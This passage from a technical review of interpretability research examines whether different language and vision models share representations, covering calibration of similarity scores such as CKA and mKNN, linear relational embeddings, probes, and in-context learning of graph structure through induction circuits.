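The chance level of mKNN is much lower and doesn't depend on width. If the two lists of neighbours are unrelated, each neighbour on one list appears on the other with probability $k/(n-1)$, so the expected score is also $k/(n-1)$. With $k = 10$ neighbours and $n = 1{,}000$ inputs, that is about 0.01.

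Both scores can be inflated when the models have many layers. Researchers rarely know which layers of two models correspond, so they often compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 pairs, and two 40-layer models give 1,600. Even if all the scores are due to chance, the highest of 1,600 will tend to exceed the highest of 144. In simulations with unrelated random models, the highest CKA score rose steadily as the number of layers increased from 2 to 128.

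### What survives calibration

Rather than derive a formula for each score, Brbic Lab estimates its chance level by shuffling the data:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $T$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, so that the vector for one caption is now paired with the vector for some other image. Use the same shuffle in every layer.
3. Compute all the scores again and keep the highest.
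4. Repeat this a few hundred times. Pool the results with $T$, sort them, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold $\tau$.
5. Report the calibrated score, $(T-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if $T$ is below the threshold.

Shuffling removes the correspondence between the two models but leaves each model's width, depth and set of points unchanged, so any remaining score is due to chance. The procedure also picks the best layer pair after every shuffle, so it corrects for that choice too. In the idealised example, the threshold is about 0.804 and the calibrated score is (0.853 − 0.804)/(1 − 0.804), or 0.25, which is the true value.

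Brbic Lab applied this to the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, using 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and 17 vision models. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with the language models' capability. Procrustes similarity, which measures how well the best rotation aligns one point cloud with the other, covers only 48 of the 204 model pairs because it requires a lot of computation.

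| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| mKNN, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| mKNN, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After the correction, the trend in neighbour overlap is almost unchanged, while the trend in the other scores shrinks or vanishes. This undermines the claim that global geometry becomes more alike as models improve. It doesn't show that the models' geometries are unrelated, since all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both CKA and mKNN. A correlation of 0.45 also remains, although the bias-corrected version of CKA gives little reason to trust it.

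Brbic Lab proposes a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are neighbours but not on how far apart inputs are. The evidence about distances came from a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close inputs, and it showed no agreement after calibration. This test is weak because such a narrow measure treats almost every input as similar only to itself. Nearly any two models therefore have a raw score close to 1, which real agreement could barely raise.

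### Neighbours and distances

CKA and mKNN differ in both their scale and the information they use. CKA uses the sizes of the similarities among all the points, while mKNN uses only which points are close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the trend in CKA could therefore have shrunk for either reason. The paper separates the two with a two-by-two design, which measures agreement on which points are near each other and agreement on distances, each at a local and a global scale.

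Their local measure is mKNN with ten neighbours. For the global one they use a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. To build it, we go through all pairs from the closest to the farthest and add a link whenever it joins two groups that are still separate. With $n$ inputs, the tree has $n-1$ links. If $T_X$ and $T_Y$ are the two models' sets of links, the overlap is

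$$S(X,Y)=\frac{|T_X\cap T_Y|}{n-1}$$

If the inputs form two distant clusters, lists of nearest neighbours may never cross the gap, but the tree has to.

To bring in distances, You and colleagues keep the same shared neighbours and links but give each a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X(i,j)-\log \tilde D_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tilde D$ is the distance divided by the 90th percentile of all distances in that model, and $\tau$ sets the tolerance. This $\tau$ is unrelated to the calibration threshold. If two models' distances for a pair differ by 10%, the pair gets a weight of 0.91 at $\tau=1$, 0.39 at $\tau=0.1$ and almost zero at $\tau=0.01$.

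They used the same Wikipedia pairs, essentially the same 204 model pairs and the same calibration. The table gives the share of the original agreement that remained at each tolerance. It also gives the average rank correlation between a language model's size and its agreement with vision models, computed within each language-model family.

| Tolerance $\tau$ | Local agreement kept | Global agreement kept | Correlation with size, local | Correlation with size, global |
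|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances ignored | 100% | 100% | 0.913 | 0.770 |
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% | 0.735 | 0.645 |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% | 0.376 | 0.388 |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.269 | 0.353 |
| 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.351 | 0.319 |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.23% | 0.293 | 0.128 |

Scores in the middle columns fall partly because a stricter tolerance lowers the score for any mismatch. If the distances to all shared neighbours differed by 10% between the models, about 91% of the agreement would remain at $\tau=1$ and 39% at $\tau=0.1$, which is close to the observed figures. This rough comparison suggests that the distances differ only moderately.

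The correlations with size are better evidence, because multiplying all the scores by the same factor would leave them unchanged. They fall at both scales from the loosest tolerance to the strictest, and the decline is statistically significant for language models and for vision models. The same pattern appeared in 143 pairs of video and language models. Larger models do seem to agree more on which items are near each other, but not much more on exact distances.

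The claim that this agreement is also global is less well supported. Unless there are ties, the spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour, because that is the input's shortest link. A link can be the shortest for at most two inputs, so at least half of the tree's links join nearest neighbours. It is therefore unsurprising that the local and global scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs. A measure restricted to links between distant clusters would be a harder test of global agreement.

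### How near the neighbours are

With 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1%, and they may not be very close. If the input is a picture of a car and the collection contains only one other, that picture may be a nearest neighbour in both models only because nothing closer is available. Koepke and colleagues tested this by searching for neighbours in much larger collections. With 15 million image-caption pairs, the mKNN of DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 to 0.008 for ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 for one. Agreement stayed stable only when they set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection's size.

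Koepke and colleagues argue that image and text models agree on broad categories but not on how items are arranged within them. Given a picture of a car and its caption, a vision model may find cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions that name the same make. If so, what Brbic Lab calls local agreement would be agreement about broad categories. The objection also applies to the study by You and colleagues, which used the same 1,024 pairs. Koepke and colleagues also found that agreement between image and text models rises with language-model capability but levels off for recent models.

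As the collection grows, more inputs compete for the ten places, which could lower the score of any two imperfectly matched models. But Koepke and colleagues report that agreement between models of the same modality remained stable in the larger collections. The disagreement over fine detail therefore seems to come from the difference between images and text, and not from the measure alone.

Most of this evidence is cross-modal. Neither Brbic Lab nor You and colleagues compare one language model with another, so their results don't show how much geometry two language models share. Two language models given the same sentences and trained on similar text will probably share more geometry than a caption model and an image model do. The corrections for width and depth, however, apply to any pair of models.

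### What a similarity score leaves out

Nearness alone doesn't identify a relation such as "parent of", so even a perfect score between two language models would not identify one. The Wikipedia experiments provide even less evidence about named relations, because each point represents a whole caption, averaged over its tokens. Two models could both place captions about the Kennedys close together without either encoding who is whose parent.

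Similarity also doesn't show that a model uses the structure. Suppose we copy a language model and retrain only its last few layers until its answers to questions about families are random. The copy and the original still produce identical vectors in the earlier layers, so CKA and mKNN are both 1 there. But only the original uses those vectors to answer questions about the Kennedys correctly.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, make a related argument from the philosophy of mind. If a horse in poor light causes the same internal state as a dog, correlation alone can't settle whether that state represents dogs or "dogs and badly lit horses". The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. One response is to look at the state's function, including what the rest of the system does with it. Landau and Keren conclude that alignment scores can show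 that two models organise their inputs similarly, but that saying what a state represents requires evidence about its causal role. For "ancestor of", that means changing the vectors for Joseph or Caroline and checking whether the model's answers change as the proposed encoding predicts. Model stitching is one such intervention, since it feeds one model's vectors into the later layers of another.

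## Relations that language models learn in training

Large language models learn relations from ordinary text, unlike the small family-tree networks. To study a relation such as "capital of", researchers can check whether a simple formula reproduces a model's step from the subject (France) to the object (Paris). They can then repeat the check for the same relation in another model.

### Replacing many layers with one affine map

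Paccanaro and Hinton designed a system to represent every relation as a matrix. In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) asked whether transformers learn to represent relations in a similar way when they are trained only to predict text.

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". Let $\mathbf{s}$ be the residual-stream vector at the last token of "France" in some middle layer, and let $\mathbf{o}$ be the final-layer vector from which the model predicts "Paris". Many nonlinear layers lie between the two, and we can write their combined effect as $\mathbf{o}=F(\mathbf{s})$. A linear relational embedding (LRE) replaces all of them with one affine map:

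$$\mathrm{LRE}(\mathbf{s})=\beta W\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}$$

Hernandez and colleagues estimated the map for each relation from eight examples:

1. Choose eight countries. For each one, write the prompt about its capital and put the other seven countries and their capitals in front as worked examples.
2. Run the model and compute the Jacobian $J_i$ for each country. This is a table of how much every number in $\mathbf{o}$ changes when we nudge each number in $\mathbf{s}$.
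3. Average the eight tables to get the matrix, $W=\frac18\sum_i J_i$.
4. Average what the tables leave unexplained to get the offset, $\mathbf{b}=\frac18\sum_i\left(F(\mathbf{s}_i)-J_i\mathbf{s}_i\right)$.

This procedure involves no training. That is an advantage over a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations, because a probe can learn a task even if the model never did.

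The factor $\beta$ corrects a systematic underestimate. A Jacobian describes tiny changes, but the step from France's vector to Italy's is large. For capitals, the output changes about four times as much between two countries as $W$ predicts. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, Hernandez and colleagues used $\beta=2.25$ for every relation, which raised the average share of correct predictions from 0.43 to 0.59. With $\beta=0$, the map gives the same answer for every subject, but it still scored 0.17.

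### Testing the map on capitals

The data set has only 24 countries. We use eight to estimate the map and the other 16 to test its faithfulness. For each test country, such as Japan, we feed its vector into the map, decode the result over the model's whole vocabulary, and check whether the top token matches the full model's prediction. For GPT-J and "capital of", the tokens matched 84 to 87% of the time, depending on which of four phrasings the prompt used. That is about 13 or 14 of the 16 countries. The figures are averages over 24 random choices of the eight examples.

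A faithful map could still describe information that the model doesn't use, so Hernandez and colleagues also ran the map backwards. Suppose we want GPT-J to answer "Rome" when the prompt is about France. We take the final vectors for the two answers and compute how far to move the vector for France:

$$\Delta\mathbf{s}=W^{\dagger}(\mathbf{o}_{\text{Rome}}-\mathbf{o}_{\text{Paris}})$$

$W^{\dagger}$ is an approximate inverse that keeps only the strongest directions of $W$, because a full inverse would mostly amplify noise. We then add $\Delta\mathbf{s}$ to the vector for France and run the rest of the model as usual. The edit succeeds if "Rome" becomes the top prediction. For capitals, it succeeded 92 to 94% of the time.

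The LRE can also recover a fact that the model is about to get wrong. When a prompt states twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then leaves a third statement unfinished, GPT-J almost always completes it with "Oslo". Hernandez and colleagues applied the LRE to the last mention of the subject in 11,891 such prompts, covering many relations. The LRE's top answer was correct in 54% of them, compared with 2% for the model's own output.

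### Which relations are linear

The data set has more than 10,000 facts across 47 relations, covering people and places, grammar (the past tense of a verb), common sense (the colour of a fruit) and stereotypes (the gender of an occupation). For 48% of the relations, an LRE reproduced the model's answers for most subjects. The tests used only facts that the model got right, so missing knowledge doesn't explain the failures on the other relations. For example, GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method tested matched its answers more than 6% of the time.

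Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, found a similar spread in a newer model, OLMo-3-7B. They tested the 28 relations whose subjects are named entities:

| Relation | Faithfulness in OLMo-3-7B |
|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 0.92 |
| Country's capital | 0.88 |
| Person's occupation | 0.71 |
| Country's currency | 0.40 |
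| Person's father | 0.07 |
| Person's mother | 0.07 |
| Company's chief executive | 0.05 |

The two parent relations rank almost at the bottom, but this is only limited evidence against a simple encoding of family trees. An LRE has to produce the father's name, out of hundreds of candidates, from the child's vector alone. A model could encode generation and gender along simple linear directions, and so answer many yes-or-no questions about pairs of people, even if no linear map leads from a child to the father's name.

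Some of the scores reflect the test more than the model. Only the first token of an answer counts, and when OLMo was asked where people studied, its first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people. Two relations with years as answers initially scored 1.00 because the tokenizer puts a bare space before the digits, and both the model and the map were predicting that space. After Rohweder and colleagues fixed this, the scores fell to 0.74 and 0.79.

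An LRE is the sum of an offset, which is the same for every subject, and a subject term, which a matrix computes from the subject's representation. Rohweder and colleagues examined the role of each part using 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The "capital" LRE gave the correct capital for 12 of them. It still gave 12 when they kept its offset but took the subject term from the "largest city" LRE, and the offset alone gave none. Most of what is specific to "capital of" therefore seems to lie in the offset, while the matrix reads out information about the country that several relations can use. The matrix isn't fully general, though, since the count fell to 6 when the subject term came from a prompt about currencies.

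This suggests that linearity depends heavily on what a model has associated with the subject before it reads the relation. To test this, Rohweder and colleagues put each subject into the neutral prompt "{} is known for" and applied an averaged Jacobian from that prompt. They then measured how highly the result ranked the model's answer for each relation. This score uses no information about the relation, yet its rank correlation with faithfulness was 0.74 across the 28 relations. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

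### A probe that finds more linearity

A low LRE score can also mean that the method is too crude. Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, trained a linear probe instead of averaging Jacobians. The probe takes as input the vector for a sentence without any question, and learns to reproduce the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer when the question is included. Training minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the model's.

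Valer and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four properties of sentences: language, tense, truth, and whether the sentence states an opinion. For tense and truth, the probe predicted both models' answers with F1 scores above 0.90 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). For language, it scored 0.98 on Llama but only 0.62 on Gemma. For opinion, it scored 0.88 on Llama, but Gemma gave nearly the same answer to every sentence, so there was little to predict. In the middle layers, where they compared the methods, the LRE performed nearly as well as the probe only for truth.

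The probe had thousands of training sentences and the LRE only a small set, so it isn't surprising that the probe did better. It also did much better than a control trained on shuffled vectors, except in the nearly constant Gemma case, so it wasn't simply fitting noise. These results show that a low LRE score is weak evidence of a nonlinear encoding. They don't show that "father of" would be linear under a better method, because the probe was tested on properties of whole sentences, each with between 2 and 20 possible answers.

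### Are the same relations linear in different models?

Suppose two models really do share their representations up to an affine map, so that $\mathbf{s}_B=P\mathbf{s}_A+\mathbf{p}$ for subjects and $\mathbf{o}_B=Q\mathbf{o}_A+\mathbf{q}$ for objects, and $P$ is invertible. If a relation is linear in model A, with $\mathbf{o}_A=W\mathbf{s}_A+\mathbf{b}$, then in model B

$$\mathbf{o}_B=QWP^{-1}(\mathbf{s}_B-\mathbf{p})+Q\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{q}$$

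This is also an affine map, so the relation has to be linear in B as well. A relation that is clearly linear in one model and clearly not in the other is therefore evidence against affine equivalence at those layers. Agreement is much weaker evidence for equivalence, because both models can have a linear map for capitals even if the two maps are unrelated.

Hernandez and colleagues compared GPT-J with GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA-13B. They ranked the relations by faithfulness in each model and correlated the rankings:

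| Pair of models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-J and GPT-2-XL | 0.85 |
| GPT-J and LLaMA-13B | 0.71 |
| GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B | 0.58 |

Largely the same relations are linear in all three models, although the match is far from exact. Part of the agreement probably comes from the test. Guessing a person's gender is easier than guessing their employer in any model, since there are fewer possible answers. The tokenizer also matters because the test counts only the first token, and GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer while LLaMA has its own. That may be one reason why the two GPT models agree best.

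Rohweder and colleagues summarise a theorem by Marconato and colleagues. Under suitable conditions, if several models give exactly the same probabilities for the next token, a relation is linear in all of them or in none. That would rule out differences in linearity that come only from how a particular training run arranged its weights. However, real models of different sizes don't give the same probabilities, and the theorem doesn't establish how similar two models must be for it to be useful.

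Hernandez and colleagues compared the scores of the maps rather than the maps themselves. A stronger test would fit $P$ and $Q$ on unrelated text and check whether $QWP^{-1}$ gives the right capitals in model B.

### Word relations and hierarchies across sizes

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (2026) covered a much wider range of model sizes. Diera and Scherp took 1,000 pairs of English words for each of four relations from the dictionary database WordNet: synonyms (happy, joyful), antonyms (happy, sad), hypernyms, where the second word is more general (dog, animal), and hyponyms, where it is more specific (dog, beagle). A fifth set contained unrelated pairs. They put every pair into neutral sentences such as "Consider A and B together" and trained a linear probe at each layer to tell the five sets apart. None of the words in the test set appeared in the probes' training set.

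| Mean accuracy over layers | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 (124M) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Hyponyms | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Hypernyms | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Synonyms | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.72 |

Accuracy rises with model size for every relation. Diera and Scherp describe a consistent order of difficulty, with antonyms easiest and synonyms hardest. The table supports this order for antonyms and hyponyms, but in Llama synonyms are second hardest.

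The rise is hard to interpret because some of it might come from width alone. Llama's vectors are eight times as wide as Pythia-70M's, so the probe has eight times as many numbers to work with. Diera and Scherp also used sparse autoencoders to find the features that the probe relied on most, then switched those features on or off. This reliably changed the probe's output in Llama, but the effect was weak or unstable in the two smaller models. Word relations are easier to read from larger models, but the experiment doesn't show whether any of the three models uses them in the same way, because it measured the effect on the probe and not on the model's own predictions.

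Models can look alike when researchers read their representations but quite different when researchers intervene on them. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied chains such as Japan, Eastern Asia, Asia. They estimated a separate LRE for each level of the hierarchy in five domains (places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics). From each LRE they derived directions for the parent concepts, such as "part of Asia". They then tested on branches they had not used for estimation. For places, they estimated the LREs on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa.

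Accuracy is the share of test items for which the closest direction belonged to the right parent. Causality is the share for which subtracting one parent's direction and adding another's made the model favour the new parent. Averaged over the five domains, on items that all four models knew, the scores were:

| Model | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.49 |
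| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.30 |

The directions identify the right parent with similar accuracy in all four models, but editing them changes the answer much less often in Qwen3 14B than in Llama 3.1 8B. For organisms, the edits worked 53% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B and 12% in Qwen3 14B. This points to a real difference in how the models encode hierarchies. Sakata and colleagues suggest that the larger Qwen model's predictions may depend on something nonlinear. Another possibility is that the edit was too weak for that model.

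Other findings held for all four. Accuracy and causality were best when the inverse map kept roughly 150 to 250 of the full vector's 3,000 to 5,000 dimensions. Each domain mostly used its own dimensions, since directions from one domain rarely changed answers in another. Still, the domains had similar shapes. Sakata and colleagues compared them with persistent homology, which records the clusters and loops that appear as we link points at growing distances. In Llama 3.1 8B, two hierarchies were typically 0.3 to 2.5 apart on this measure, while a hierarchy and a set of ordinary nouns were about 4.3 apart. These comparisons are between domains within one model, so they don't show that the hierarchy of places has the same shape in Llama as in Qwen, although the same method could test that.

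In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) studied how a model represents which relation a text is about. They gave models a passage that made the relation clear and probed the activations just before the second entity's name. The probe picked one of five relations, given five examples of each. It was most accurate when its inputs were the contributions of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between positions. Its accuracy was then between 89.7 and 91.1% in three Llama models (1, 3 and 8 billion parameters) and one Qwen model (4 billion). When the probe was limited to what the heads copied from the first entity, accuracy fell to about 65% in all four models.

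The probe did better on some relations than others, and Popovič and Färber found several properties that predict which, including how many different objects a relation allows, how well connected its entities are, and how similar the example sentences are to each other. These are properties of the relation or the text, so they would favour the same relations in any model. As with the LRE rankings, the same relations can therefore be easy in different models even if the models don't share an encoding.

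### Factual recall in Mamba

All of these models are transformers. Mamba has no attention heads, so it can't fetch a fact about France from the position of the word "France" in the way a transformer does. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), Sharma, Atkinson and Bau compared Mamba with a transformer of similar size. They replaced activations one place at a time to see where this changed the model's answer. In Mamba, as in transformers, the middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject, and the later layers at the last token of the prompt. They also examined whether relations are linear in Mamba, and concluded that the two architectures recall facts in many similar ways.

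This is some of the best evidence that a model doesn't need attention to first gather facts about the subject and later pick out the relevant one. But two models can look up France at the same stage and still store it in unrelated coordinates. An informative test for relations would compare a Mamba and a Pythia model trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. If the same relations were linear in both, and a map fitted on other text carried one model's LRE over to the other, architecture would matter little.

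### The Kennedys in large models

Baek and colleagues extended the work on family trees to large models. Before the question, their system prompt told each model to recall the Kennedy family tree. They took each person's vector at the first name. A transformer processes text from left to right, so at that point it has not yet processed the relation or the second person. The vector can therefore hold only what the model already associates with the first person.

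Baek and colleagues compared models layer by layer using centered kernel alignment (CKA). Similarity tended to be highest in the early-to-middle layers and between models of similar size. A third of the way through the network, most of the Llama models had similar representations. Within a single model, the layers usually split into two blocks, which the researchers interpreted as a stage that forms concepts and a later stage that predicts the next token.

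These scores are hard to trust, because the comparison has a few dozen people and thousands of dimensions, and unrelated models can get high CKA scores when there are so few inputs. Baek and colleagues did not calibrate the scores against chance, and chance alone could produce some of the patterns. If two models have $d_1$ and $d_2$ effective dimensions and we compare them on $n$ people, the expected score for unrelated vectors is roughly

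$$\sqrt{\frac{d_1}{n+d_1}\cdot\frac{d_2}{n+d_2}}$$

With 30 people, two unrelated models with 20 effective dimensions each have a similarity score of about 0.40, two with 5 each score 0.14, and a mixed pair scores 0.24. Layers or models that spread their variance over more directions will therefore look more alike even if they share nothing. This could explain why a group of large models look similar, but not why small models resemble each other more than they resemble large ones, so chance probably doesn't explain all of the similarity. Shuffling the people in one model and recomputing the scores, as Brbic Lab does, would show how much similarity remains beyond chance.

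Baek and colleagues also examined the principal components of the people's vectors, the directions along which the vectors vary most. The first component often encoded gender, and the next ones carried some information about generation. The small networks trained on 18 relations had learned the same two features, which Baek and colleagues take as further support for universality. But first names could also explain the result. Any model trained on English text can infer gender from "Rose" or "John", whether or not it has learned the family tree. First names also go in and out of fashion, so they give some indication of generation. Repeating the analysis on unrelated people with the same first names would show how much comes from the family tree.

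The most direct link between large and small networks is an experiment with Llama-3.1-70B. Baek and colleagues first limited the tree to people whose relations the model could identify. Starting from the root, they added a person only if the model answered yes for every true relation with the people already included and answered more than 80% of all the questions correctly. They then took the first 10 principal components of these people's vectors, fitted an almost affine map, and fed the result into the decoders of small networks. The decoders performed better with Llama's vectors than with random ones.

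That result is real, but the baseline is easy to beat. Random vectors contain no information about the people, so any vectors that reflect gender or generation should do better. The map is also very flexible for so few people. With 10 components as input, its affine part has 11 adjustable numbers for each output coordinate, which is enough to place 11 people anywhere. The quadratic part adds 55 more, although Baek and colleagues keep that part small. A fairer baseline would use Llama's own vectors but shuffle which person each one belongs to, which would keep the arrangement of the vectors and break only their link to the family.

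This evidence is consistent with large models sharing an encoding of the Kennedys, but it would look much the same if they shared only a rough encoding of who is male and who is old. Baek and colleagues add that large models answer badly on relations such as "uncle" and "brother-in-law" when they can't reason step by step, so the models may not have much of an encoding of those relations to share.

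### How much the training text explains

If models do agree on which relations are linear, their training data might explain why. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) found that a relation is more likely to be linear if its subjects and objects often appear together in the training text. The link held at every stage of training, so the gains in capability that come with training don't explain it.

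Older work on word vectors gives a reason to expect this. Suppose a simple model gives each word $w$ a vector $\mathbf{v}_w$ and each context word $x$ a vector $\mathbf{u}_x$, and trains them so that

$$\mathbf{v}_w\cdot\mathbf{u}_x=\log\frac{p(x\mid w)}{p(x)}$$

where $p(x\mid w)$ is how often $x$ appears near $w$. Subtracting the equation for France from the one for Paris gives

$$(\mathbf{v}_{\text{Paris}}-\mathbf{v}_{\text{France}})\cdot\mathbf{u}_x=\log\frac{p(x\mid\text{Paris})}{p(x\mid\text{France})}$$

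A word such as "mayor" is more common near "Paris" than near "France". Suppose it is more common near "Rome" than near "Italy" by the same factor, and that every other context word also has a factor that is the same for all countries. Then, as long as the context vectors span the whole space, the step from a country to its capital is always the same vector. Adding a fixed vector is the simplest kind of affine map, and here it follows from word counts alone, regardless of the random seed or the architecture.

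Real text meets this condition only roughly ("Seine" co-occurs with "Paris" differently than with "Rome"), and a transformer does more than look up word vectors. Hernandez and colleagues found that maps that only add a fixed vector were less faithful than full LREs. The derivation shows how word statistics can produce a linear relation, but it doesn't explain the matrix that large models seem to need.

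Rohweder and colleagues tested the frequency account on OLMo, whose training text is public. They counted the documents that mention both the subject and the object of each fact. Across relations, this count had a rank correlation of 0.46 with faithfulness. The correlation was slightly higher for the frequency of the object alone, at 0.57, and much lower for the frequency of the subject, at 0.14. These figures come from 28 relations and many exploratory comparisons, so the differences between them may not mean much. All three are below the 0.74 they got from the neutral prompt. How often the subject and object appear together seems to be part of the explanation, perhaps because it makes the object one of the things the model associates with the subject.

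The errors on individual countries also fit this. The "capital" map produced the right capital for 7 of the 9 countries in the original data set, but for only 5 of 13 countries that are rarer in text. Its output for both Ivory Coast and Morocco was "Paris", a famous city with strong links to both countries.

If the training text is the main cause of linear relations, two models trained on the same corpus should have the same ones, whatever their size or architecture. Models trained on different corpora should differ on relations whose subjects and objects appear together often in one corpus and rarely in the other. Most large models learn from overlapping collections of web pages and books, so this account predicts widespread agreement even if nothing pushes them towards one best representation. The Pythia models are trained on nearly identical text, so agreement among them fits both explanations.

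Researchers could test whether a relation becomes linear because its word pairs often appear together by training two copies of the same model on text that differs only in how often countries appear with their currencies. If the relation became linear in only one copy, the data would be the cause, and the link with frequency would no longer rest on correlations. Word counts would then explain why two different models both have a linear map for capitals, but researchers would still have to check whether an affine change of coordinates turns one map into the other.

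## Relations that are given in the prompt

Researchers can avoid two problems with real facts by inventing relations and stating them in the prompt. Two models can agree that Paris is the capital of France because they were trained on the same web pages, and any model can infer from the name "Rose" that a Kennedy is a woman. Baek and colleagues described a made-up family ("Paul is a parent of John. John is a parent of Eric.") and asked whether one person was an ancestor of another, which a model can't answer from memorised facts about real families.

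The researcher also knows the whole graph and can generate others with different names and shapes. A map or probe fitted on some invented families can therefore be tested on others, which isn't possible with the Kennedys alone. But the models learned to read such prompts in training, so similar training text could still explain why two models handle an invented family in the same way.

### Words on a grid

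In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave models a graph without describing it. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid and took a random walk, moving at each step to a word directly above, below or beside the last one. The prompt listed the words visited, and the model had to continue the list with a valid next word. When the words were arranged in a ring, the prompt listed random pairs of neighbours instead.

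They then averaged each word's residual-stream vectors over the latest 50 tokens and plotted the averages along their first two principal components. As the walk grew longer, the points for Llama-3.1-8B formed a grid, with neighbouring words next to each other. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in layer 6, presumably because both are fruits. By layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching the arrangement given in the prompt.

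Park and colleagues measured this with the Dirichlet energy,

$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert\mathbf{h}_i-\mathbf{h}_j\rVert^2$$

where $\mathbf{h}_i$ is the average vector for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. Low energy means that neighbours lie close together. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy, the total probability it gave to valid next words, began to rise quickly. They found the same order of events in Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, although the ring in the smallest model appeared in the second and third components rather than the first two.

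*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) replicated the effect in three Gemma 3 models (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and OLMo-2-13B. In some combinations of model and graph, the structure appeared early and then degraded. Together, the two studies cover nine models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

This agreement may have more to do with the graph than with the models. Park and colleagues proved that if a set of vectors has the lowest possible energy without collapsing, the graph alone determines its first two principal components. Any two models that reach this state will therefore have the same first two components, even if they reach it in different ways.

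What a model learned in training can also influence its representations more than the prompt does. When Park and colleagues linked non-consecutive days of the week in a ring, the first two principal components still showed the ordinary week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, though, the model followed the new order in its predictions.

### Whether the grid guides the prediction

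Park and colleagues suggest that the model predicts valid steps by working out the graph's structure. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that copying is enough. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the walk, an induction circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. This prediction is always valid because consecutive words in the walk are neighbours in the graph. The circuit uses two kinds of attention heads. Previous-token heads copy information about each word into the next position, and induction heads use that information to find what followed the current word earlier.

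On this account, the grid is a by-product of the copying. A previous-token head adds something of the preceding word to each word's vector, and the preceding word is always a neighbour. Suppose ten words form a ring and start with vectors of equal length, all at right angles to each other. If each word is preceded equally often by its two neighbours, its average vector becomes

$$\tilde{\mathbf{e}}_i=\mathbf{e}_i+\tfrac12\left(\mathbf{e}_{i-1}+\mathbf{e}_{i+1}\right)$$

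The cosine similarity is now 2/3 for neighbours, 1/6 for words two steps apart and 0 for words further apart. Mixing each word with its neighbours was enough to make the vectors reflect distance along the ring. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors on a four-by-four grid, and one round of mixing produced a clear grid in the plot.

Both accounts predict the picture, so the evidence has to come from interventions. Arditi switched off attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. In an independent blog post, *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed the directions in which the grid appears.

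| Removed from the model | Accuracy | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 0.90 | both |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | Arditi |
| 4 strongest induction heads | about 0.60 | Arditi |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | Arditi |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | Arditi |
| Three directions containing the grid | 0.70 | Ransome |
| Three random directions | 0.90 | Ransome |
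| The grid's directions and 32 previous-token heads | 0.20 | Ransome |

Chance is about 0.19, because a word has three neighbours on average among the 16 words. Without the 32 induction heads, the plot still showed a grid but accuracy fell by more than half, so the grid alone isn't enough for good predictions. Without the previous-token heads, the grid disappeared as well. Arditi acknowledges that the account doesn't explain why the grid becomes clear only much later in the walk when these heads are active from the start.

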